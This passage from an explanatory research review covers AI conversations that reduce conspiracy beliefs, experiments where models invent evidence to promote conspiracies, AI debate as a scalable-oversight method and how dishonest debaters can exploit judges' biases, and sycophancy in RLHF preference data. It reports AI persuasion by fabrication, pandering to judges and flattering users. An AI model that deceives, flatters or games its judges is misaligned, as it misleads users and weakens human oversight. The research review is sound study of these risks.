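Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of them with 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. The facts and evidence seem to account for most of the effect. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method even reduced belief in theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic identity.

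### When few facts are available

Long-standing conspiracy theories already have rebuttals that a language model can learn from its training data. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when little was known about either event.

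The conversations reduced believers' confidence in their theories by about 7 points in both cases, compared with an unrelated conversation. A plain list of the known facts reduced it by only about 1 point. After the attempt on Trump's life, the AI relied less on facts than it did with older theories, and more often asked people what would change their minds or pointed out that unanswered questions aren't evidence of a plot.

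Republicans believed the theories more strongly than Democrats did, but the AI's effect on belief did not differ reliably between the parties. This fits Coppock's idea of parallel updating, although the estimate for the Trump theories was uncertain enough to allow a modest difference.

The researchers also checked whether the conversations made people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police charged a second man with trying to kill him. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. They scored about 3 points lower on belief in conspiracies in general, but this result was barely statistically significant.

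### Can AI talk people into conspiracy theories?

The AI's success in talking believers out of mostly false theories doesn't by itself show that true claims are more persuasive than false ones, because the AI might have been just as persuasive if it had argued for something false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had to rate it between 25 and 75 to take part. The researchers then randomly chose whether an AI would argue for or against that theory. They let the AI invent evidence in all but one experiment. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

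The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. The three newer models in the table moved people by about 20 points on average in each direction.

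Participants had little chance to check details during a five-to-ten-minute conversation, and an invented statistic looks much like a real one. They even rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory.

These averages could still hide a small truth advantage. Participants said they learned more new information from the AI that promoted the theory, perhaps because they had already heard the usual rebuttals. If novelty is persuasive, it may have made up for some weakness in the case for the false theory.

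In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory more often produced small changes.

The AI didn't have to say much that was false to mislead people. Among the newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims when promoting a theory (41%, versus 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini) but raised belief the most. In the GPT-4o experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

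Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments gave truth an advantage, partly because in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the conspiracy theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without that instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. In these cases, truth had an advantage because of how the AI behaved, not because people judged the arguments better.

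People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against their theory lowered the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by 9 points at most. People may worry that posting something false would hurt their reputation, which would give truth an advantage in what they share even when it has none in what they believe.

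### Does truth have an advantage with committed people?

The 2024 study shows that evidence can move committed believers, but it only tested persuasion towards the better-supported view. The 2026 experiments tested both directions and found that a persuasive AI can move undecided people towards falsehood about as easily as towards truth, but they excluded anyone who was firmly committed. Neither shows whether committed people move further for true arguments than for false ones.

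To find out, researchers would have to try talking firm skeptics into false theories as well as talking firm believers out of them. They would also need to follow people for longer. The effect of the 2024 conversations lasted at least two months, but in the 2026 experiments researchers corrected the AI's false claims immediately, for ethical reasons, so we don't know whether the false beliefs would have lasted as long.

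A judge's commitment also affects whether a change in belief changes the verdict. A 12-point drop in belief changes the verdict of a judge who starts at 55, but a judge who starts at 90 will still call the claim true. An AI that argues for one side can therefore change an undecided judge's verdict much more easily than a committed judge's. This is true even when its argument is dishonest, so undecided judges are easier to mislead, though they may be fairer at the start.

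Participants in these experiments also had nobody to rebut the AI while it was making its case. In the first experiment, a second AI then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims the first had made for the theory. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, the researchers had just warned participants that the first AI might have used false information, and the second AI had the last word. A rebuttal may lower belief less in an ordinary debate, where the judge gets no such warning and the dishonest side can reply.

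## Does truth win AI debates when judges hold prior beliefs?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and rebut each other over several rounds before a judge decides which answer is right. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears from only one AI system, which argues for an assigned answer whether or not that answer is true. She can ask it questions, but nobody contradicts it. Consultancy resembles the usual way of collecting preference data, in which a rater reads an AI's answer without hearing from anyone who disagrees with it.

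Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who can't work out the answer herself may still be able to follow an argument about it, and developers could train the systems to win her verdict.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one system claims that a bridge is safe and supports this with 200 pages of calculations. The judge can't check them all. But if the claim is false, the other system needs to find only one bad step, such as a line that overstates the strength of the bolts, and the judge can check that line.

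Debate can fail if the liar's argument is so convoluted that nobody can find the bad step, or if the judge sees the bad step but doesn't recognize it as bad. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Mistaken prior beliefs are one source of such errors, and a debater may be able to guess what the judge believes.

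### How a prior belief can decide a debate

Under Bayes' rule, a judge's prior belief affects her conclusion even when she weighs the arguments fairly. Suppose the best argument for the true answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 8, and the best argument for the false answer divides them by 4. A judge who hears both should double her odds on the true answer. The table shows how likely three judges think the true answer is, before and after hearing both arguments.

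| Before | After a debate | After a consultant argues for the truth | After a consultant argues for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 96% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 8% |

The debate moves all three judges towards the truth, but the third still gives the wrong verdict. In the consultancies, all three side with the consultant. If consultants argue for the truth half the time, each judge will be right half the time.

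So debate helps the neutral judge most in this example. It protects the first judge from a dishonest consultant. The third judge gives more correct verdicts in consultancy, because half the time she hears only the case for the truth.

The example leaves out rebuttals, which are supposed to be debate's main advantage. If the honest debater exposes a flaw that cuts the false argument's strength from 4 to 2, the third judge ends at 57% and gives the right verdict. Whether truth wins before such a judge depends on how much a rebuttal weakens the false argument and whether she gives the rebuttal the weight it deserves.

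If the third judge also wanted the false answer and had the bias that Thaler measured (equivalent to an extra signal of about 1.2 to 1 in its favor), she would end the original debate 36% confident in the true answer instead of 40%. This small change could decide a closer case.

### Stories the judges had not read

In the first successful experiments with human judges, nobody had a reason to prefer either answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

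Earlier experiments with the same collection of stories had found no benefit from debate. Those debates lasted only one or two turns, and the judges could skim the story, which reduced the debaters' advantage over them.

Khan and colleagues also used hidden stories, with AI systems as debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made the debaters more persuasive by, for example, having a model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one the judge was most likely to approve. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer, so judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas they became less accurate as consultants did. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time after a debate. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right then than after a consultancy.

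These results are good evidence for the premise in a favorable case. A judge who has never read a story has few prior beliefs about it and no stake in which character is the thief. The honest debater also has a text that supports its answer.

Debate's lead over consultancy can also make debate look more useful than it is. As the table above suggests, consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) made this comparison with AI judges, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, it didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone.

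*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helps AI judges when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In its experiments on code, logic and mathematics, debate made judges accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Debate therefore increased the judges' truth sensitivity, which it must do to overcome a gap between a judge's acceptance thresholds.

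### COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions people already had opinions about. They recruited Americans with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19, including its origin and how well vaccines and masks work. Participants judged disputed factual claims before and after a debate or a consultancy. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. The table shows how often participants judged the COVID-19 claims correctly.

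| Judges | Set-up | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount for mainstream judges and skeptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges benefited most, but this is based on comparing accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Debate led by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptics. The mainstream lead is larger mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. And 2.7 of the skeptics' 4.7 points existed before the arguments, because skeptics in the debate group happened to begin with more correct answers than those in the consultancy group.

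The fall among mainstream judges is about what we would expect if many of them simply deferred to the consultant. If a share *k* of judgments adopt the consultant's answer regardless of its merits, and the consultant is right half the time, then

accuracy after = (1 − *k*) × accuracy before + *k* × 50%.

*k* would have to be about 56% to lower accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Deference of this kind would have lowered the skeptics' accuracy too, so they must have done something else. They seem to have followed consultants more often when the consultants were right.

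The difference in accuracy between mainstream judges and skeptics could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that skeptics are harder to fool. After a consultancy, mainstream judges had 0.70 times the skeptics' odds of being right, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.10. After a debate, they had 1.10 times the skeptics' odds, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.71. The difference between the groups also did not vary significantly between consultancy and debate.

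Debate also beat consultancy on climate change, but by less than on COVID-19. Its lead on COVID-19, averaged over the two groups of judges, was about 10 points, the top of the 4 to 10 point range that Rahman and colleagues give for the two subjects together.

Two AI models also classified the arguments. They agreed that the debaters had presented conflicting evidence on 67% of the COVID-19 claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Appeals to emotion or personal stories were rare. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer presented conflicting evidence somewhat less often than those arguing for the right one, and more often urged the judge to think critically. This fits the premise that the truth has more evidence behind it, although consultants arguing for the wrong answer can urge critical thinking without any evidence.

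These judges had prior beliefs and probably a stake, since opinions about vaccines and masks became tied to political identity in the United States. Debate helped both groups, which is encouraging. But the skeptics started only about two points behind the mainstream judges in the debate condition and four in the consultancy condition, so their general outlook can't have misled them much on these claims.

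Group averages can also hide a strong congruence effect. The biased judge in the earlier model of two-sided arguments picked the true answer about 95% of the time when it suited her and 42% of the time when it didn't. If half of the true answers suited her, she would be right about 68% of the time overall, close to both groups' accuracy after a debate. To see whether debate overcomes prior beliefs, we need to know how it affects judges who initially favor the false answer.

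### Mirror life and supersonic aircraft

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to start with the wrong belief, so that debate could mislead as many people as it could correct.

They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from those views. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

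Each judge chose between two specific statements and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each writing three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The debaters didn't know what she believed, and neither had access to a hidden text. Each judge saw only one debate, so no earlier debate could affect her verdict.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy left accuracy effectively unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. These judges started so close to 50% that, by the formula above, deferring to the consultant would hardly have changed their accuracy. Accuracy could still have risen if consultants had been noticeably more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but it did not rise.

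The debate percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 were right afterwards. From these numbers we can learn something about the judges who started out wrong. If *x* of the 38 judges who were right changed to the wrong answer, then 15 + *x* of the 54 who were wrong must have changed to the right one. The share of wrong judges who were corrected is larger than the share of right judges who were misled whenever

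(15 + *x*) / 54 > *x* / 38,

which holds unless *x* is at least 36. So unless nearly all the judges who started out right changed their minds, the debates corrected people at a higher rate than they misled them.

But some of the improvement may not have come from the debates. People who know nothing about a subject and guess twice will average 50% on the second guess, whatever they scored on the first. The debate group started below 50%, so fresh guesses alone could have produced more than half of its 16-point gain. The consultancy group had no low start to recover from. If 92 people chose at random, 53 or more of them would be right about 9% of the time, so the final accuracy is weaker evidence than the size of the improvement suggests. After the arguments, the debate group was 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

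Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction spread to related questions. For example, after reading the debate about American policy, a judge might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. If the debate had convinced her that these aircraft carried passengers, she should get this right too. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They treat this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

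Judges who started out less confident benefited more from debate, as we would expect if undecided judges' verdicts are easier to change. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more likely to be right, which would help a developer who wanted to train only on the more reliable verdicts.

The choice of topics suits research on oversight, where the worry is about questions beyond the judge's expertise, but it makes the experiment a weak test of prior beliefs. Few people care enough about whether mirror life is dangerous to defend their view against good evidence. Many of the participants' beliefs may have been hunches they formed when they saw the two statements, and hunches are much easier to correct than opinions people have already defended to others.

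### Can AI judges stand in for biased people?

Researchers can run thousands of debates with AI judges for the cost of a few with human judges. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges and found that, in most settings, debate did not produce the gains it had for human judges. When the AI judges were not told what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Debate seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

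Both of these models were far more accurate than the human judges before and after the debate, although the paper's title suggests that people are better suited to judging debates than weaker AI models are. A judge who is already right 85% of the time has little room to improve and more correct answers that a clever falsehood could overturn. Debate improved people's judgments more, which matters if the aim is to get the most out of human supervision, but the results don't show that people should replace these models as judges on these subjects.

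Rahman and colleagues prompted AI judges with personas that matched the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. This seems to conflict with Carro and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different models and subjects, and these figures compare levels of accuracy, not improvements.

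The personas also failed to make the AI judges behave much like the people they were based on. After a debate, AI judges with personas gave the same verdict as the human judges 66% of the time, slightly less often than AI judges without them (68%). Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time. So a persona may describe what someone believes without making the model respond as she would to an argument against it. A person's opinion about vaccines is tied to other things she knows and people she trusts, whereas the model has only a short description.

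We can learn little about people with a real stake in the answer from AI judges that are prompted to hold a belief. If such a judge changes its verdict after a debate, the argument may have been good, or the model may have stopped acting as if it held the belief. If the verdict stays the same, the model may only be following its prompt.

### What happens when debaters adapt to the judge?

A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to say what the judge wants to hear. In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether four AI models would do this, using questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model the same questions repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and let the model choose which side to argue.

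In both debates and consultancies, the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might have to choose between arguing for its own view and arguing for the view of a judge described as vindictive and fond of vigilante justice.

This is more dangerous in consultancy, because when a consultant picks the answer the judge would welcome, nobody defends the other one. Debate rules can require someone to argue for each side. Even in the "open" debates some researchers have tried, where a debater chooses its own answer, the opponent has to argue for the alternative.

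The choice may not even have helped the models win. They were more persuasive when they argued for positions they had favored beforehand, which supports the idea that lying convincingly is hard. Oddly, when an AI model other than the judge compared the arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The experiment doesn't show whether pandering would have worked on a judge who really had the outlook described to the debaters, because the judge was an AI model that Carro and colleagues had told to be objective and had not given that outlook.

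Debate may succeed here partly because developers train current models to be truthful, and such a model may argue weakly for an answer it takes to be false. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed the debaters to keep to a consistent line because they worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position. The previous section described a similar case, in which a model that was supposed to promote conspiracy theories often argued against them. If truth owes part of its advantage to weak arguments for false answers, that advantage could shrink once developers train debaters to win.

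By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive by optimizing them for a judge's approval increased truth's advantage, even with judges they had not been optimized for. But the judges had no prior beliefs to exploit, and the honest debater could quote from the story.

Telling debaters the judge's beliefs did no visible harm in Rahman and colleagues' experiments with AI judges. Accuracy after debates was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters had the same information, so the honest one could also choose the evidence most likely to persuade that judge. However, they had only read a description of the judge, and a debater trained over many thousands of verdicts could learn much subtler things about which misleading arguments its judges accept. Carro and colleagues mention recent work in which training with a weaker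 AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points among people with no evident stake in the answer. A debater may therefore be able to sway a judge without knowing the judge's opinions.

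### Do prior beliefs make debate less useful?

Human judges were right up to 88% of the time about stories they hadn't read, about 70% of the time about COVID-19 and 58% of the time about unfamiliar science. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute these differences in accuracy to prior beliefs.

The hidden stories probably account for much of the difference. When the debaters have a text that the judge can't see, even a few sentences from it can give her information she couldn't get otherwise. In the science debates, the debaters had only their general knowledge, and the judge had to decide which of two confident accounts to trust. Debates between AI systems also did not consistently help AI judges when there was no hidden text, though those experiments did not focus on prior beliefs.

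The subjects also differ. The answer to a question about a story is somewhere in a few thousand words, while a claim about masks may depend on dozens of studies of uneven quality, so even a neutral judge would find the claim harder to assess. Nor does the order of the three results match how much the answers likely mattered to people. They did worst on the science questions, where they had the least reason to care about the answer, and better on COVID-19, where they had the most.

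Researchers would have to keep the question, evidence and debaters the same and change only the judge's prior beliefs to isolate the effect of those beliefs. Isolating the effect of a stake would require assigning one at random, which no published AI debate experiment seems to have done. Rahman and colleagues selected judges for the opinions they already held, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a stake from that of different prior knowledge.

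Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could use invented teams, as in the experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece, or tell a judge that she will receive five dollars if a particular answer turns out to be true. Her verdict wouldn't affect that payment, so she would want the answer to be true but gain nothing by lying. A second, larger payment for a correct verdict would encourage her to say what she thinks. If each answer were true in half of the debates, the researchers could measure how often judges picked the true answer when they wanted it to be true and when they didn't.

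They would also need some judges with no financial stake in either answer, and consultancies run alongside the debates. If a stake lowered accuracy in consultancies but not in debates, that would be strong evidence that an opponent's rebuttals can overcome what a judge wants to believe. If it lowered accuracy equally in both, debate would still be useful for the information it brings out, but it wouldn't remove the need to choose judges carefully.

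## Whose beliefs enter the preference data used to train AI?

Rahman and colleagues asked their debate judges what they believed about COVID-19. Developers who collect preference data usually know much less about their raters, who may also have very different reasons to care about the answer.

A hired annotator often compares answers to a stranger's question. If the question is whether sugar makes bread rise faster, the annotator may have a prior belief, but she has no reason to want either answer to be true. She may well have a stake if the question is about abortion. A user who rates an answer to her own question often has a greater stake in it. A user who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister probably hopes to hear that she was.

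Hired annotators make comparisons specifically for training. These annotators are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they sometimes choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. They also vote on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers, usually from different models.

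*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For PRISM, a research dataset, participants rated answers to prompts they had written themselves.

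### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. To find out whether raters encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

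Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would win at most about 56 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons. Raters also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the mistake. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They weren't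 the users who held these misconceptions, so they had little reason to want them to be true, but some may have believed them too.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 was no more reliable on the hardest misconceptions, where it scored the answer that agreed with the misconception higher 45% of the time. It also scored agreeing answers higher than corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time, though it may have been rewarding the fuller answer more than the agreement.

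Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader assess both the user's claims and how far each answer agreed with them. The grader matched people's judgments on about 92% of test cases. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The last is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, designed to study diverse values.

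The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

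Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter people. Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favored it slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it.

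These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues also found a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, and they tried to separate it from a preference for truth by including truthfulness among the 23 features. This separation is only as good as GPT-4's ability to recognize the more truthful answer. If GPT-4 missed some cases, part of the apparent preference for agreement was a preference for correct answers.

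### Agreement with the user or with the rater?

Both these analyses measured whether an answer agreed with the user, whereas the congruence effect concerns agreement with the rater. Most preference datasets don't record what raters believed about the claim, so researchers usually have to infer the effect from raters' choices.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes two reasons a rater might choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. She may know the user is wrong but like the answer's supportive tone, or she may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct.

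We can't tell these reasons apart from the choices alone. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That could happen if every rater slightly preferred supportive answers and chose them 59% of the time. It could also happen if 18% of raters shared the user's belief and always chose the answer that affirmed it, while the other 82% chose at random (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59). The table also suggests that some of the preference is for true answers. A developer could discourage a preference for supportive answers by changing the instructions, but raters who share a misconception need evidence against it.

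Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a mistaken prompt presumably believes it. They did not test this. The Chatbot Arena figures offer some support, since its voters are ordinary users and they favored agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. From the least to the most consequential claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. We might expect this difference if users have a stake in their own questions and crowdworkers mostly don't.

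However, the datasets differ in other ways. Chatbot Arena's two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have come from the better model. Visitors to a public website also ask different questions than crowdworkers doing a paid task. And the overall figure is 59% in both datasets, which would be odd if rating one's own prompts mattered a great deal.

In a cleaner test, the user who wrote the prompt and independent raters would judge the same pairs of answers. Before seeing the answers, each person would estimate how likely the user's claim was to be true. Researchers could then compare the judgments of users and independent raters who held the same belief.

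### From raters' choices to the model's answers

A small preference for agreement in the data makes a model more sycophantic only under some conditions, which Shapira and colleagues worked out. Usually, a reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores corresponds to the log-odds that raters choose one answer over the other. Light training on these scores makes the model agree with a mistake more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

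Suppose a model can give one answer that agrees with the user or any of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. Overall, they prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. If we set the agreeing answer's score to 0, nine corrections score ln(40/60) = −0.41 each and the tenth scores ln(99/1) = 4.60. The corrections average about +0.09, so light training would make the model slightly more likely to correct the user. One strongly preferred correction can thus outweigh raters' general preference for agreement, and one very appealing piece of flattery could likewise outweigh a general preference for correction.

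Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the user's mistake more likely on those prompts and less likely on the rest.

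Those scores may exaggerate what raters wanted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models can turn modest skews in their training data into stronger preferences.

Sycophancy can spread through data that doesn't reward it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined preference pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally. When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Sycophancy still passed to the model trained on these pairs, so a model's sycophancy doesn't prove that its raters liked sycophantic answers.

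### Who are the raters?

Developers have often chosen raters for their skill. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that Anthropic's researchers looked for people who wrote well, hoping they would also judge well. It reports a 63% agreement rate in that project, compared with 50% by chance.

PRISM has much more information about its raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the dataset, describes 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Before rating anything, they gave their age, education and other background details, described their values in their own words, and wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then started conversations on subjects they chose and rated answers from up to four models. PRISM also includes samples of 300 people that match the American and British populations by age, gender and ethnicity.

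*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its participants tend to be young, white and educated, although they are more diverse than the raters in some earlier datasets. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists nine participant characteristics for PRISM, including religion and region but not political affiliation. Researchers can therefore directly compare the ratings of religious and non-religious participants, but not those of supporters of different parties. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so ratings may differ between groups partly because the groups asked about different things.

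How much of raters' disagreement comes from identity depends on what they are rating. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reviews research on tasks such as detecting hate speech and reports that identity seems to matter most when the content is about the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text.

Identity may matter little in judgments of everyday behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in a range of scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. But groups with similar averages could still disagree about particular scenarios, and demographics are weak evidence of what someone believes about vaccines or taxes.

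Some disagreement is noise that annotators' backgrounds can't explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rated the same kind of short greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Developers often check the quality of preference data by measuring how often raters agree, but this can't detect a mistake that most of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions. If strain affects all the raters in a project in the same way, they may agree on biased judgments. The same applies to beliefs, because ten raters who share a misconception will look more reliable than ten who are divided over it.

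### Does a left-leaning reward model mean left-leaning raters?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies of finished chatbots and reports that most leading models lean left, mildly to strongly, on highly polarized topics, though models lean right on some subjects. This lean alone doesn't show that the raters' politics caused it.

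Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for political bias. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

They then trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of base model. (A *base model* has learned to predict text but has had no further training.) These "truthful" reward models had seen no preference data, yet they favored left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations. Raters' preferences can't have caused this lean, though they may have contributed to the one in the ordinary reward models.

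The models might also have learned to favor the left generally if the datasets contained many facts that support left-wing positions. But only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others had any political content, and Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. To check whether wording caused the lean, they also trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. This model showed a similar lean on the facts that AI models had written for the study, so wording probably explains the result there, but it didn't show a similar lean on the other three datasets.

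The lean also varied by topic. The table gives Fulay and colleagues' estimates of the overall lean and the lean on each topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order of topics within each column can be compared.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | "Truthful" reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
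| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
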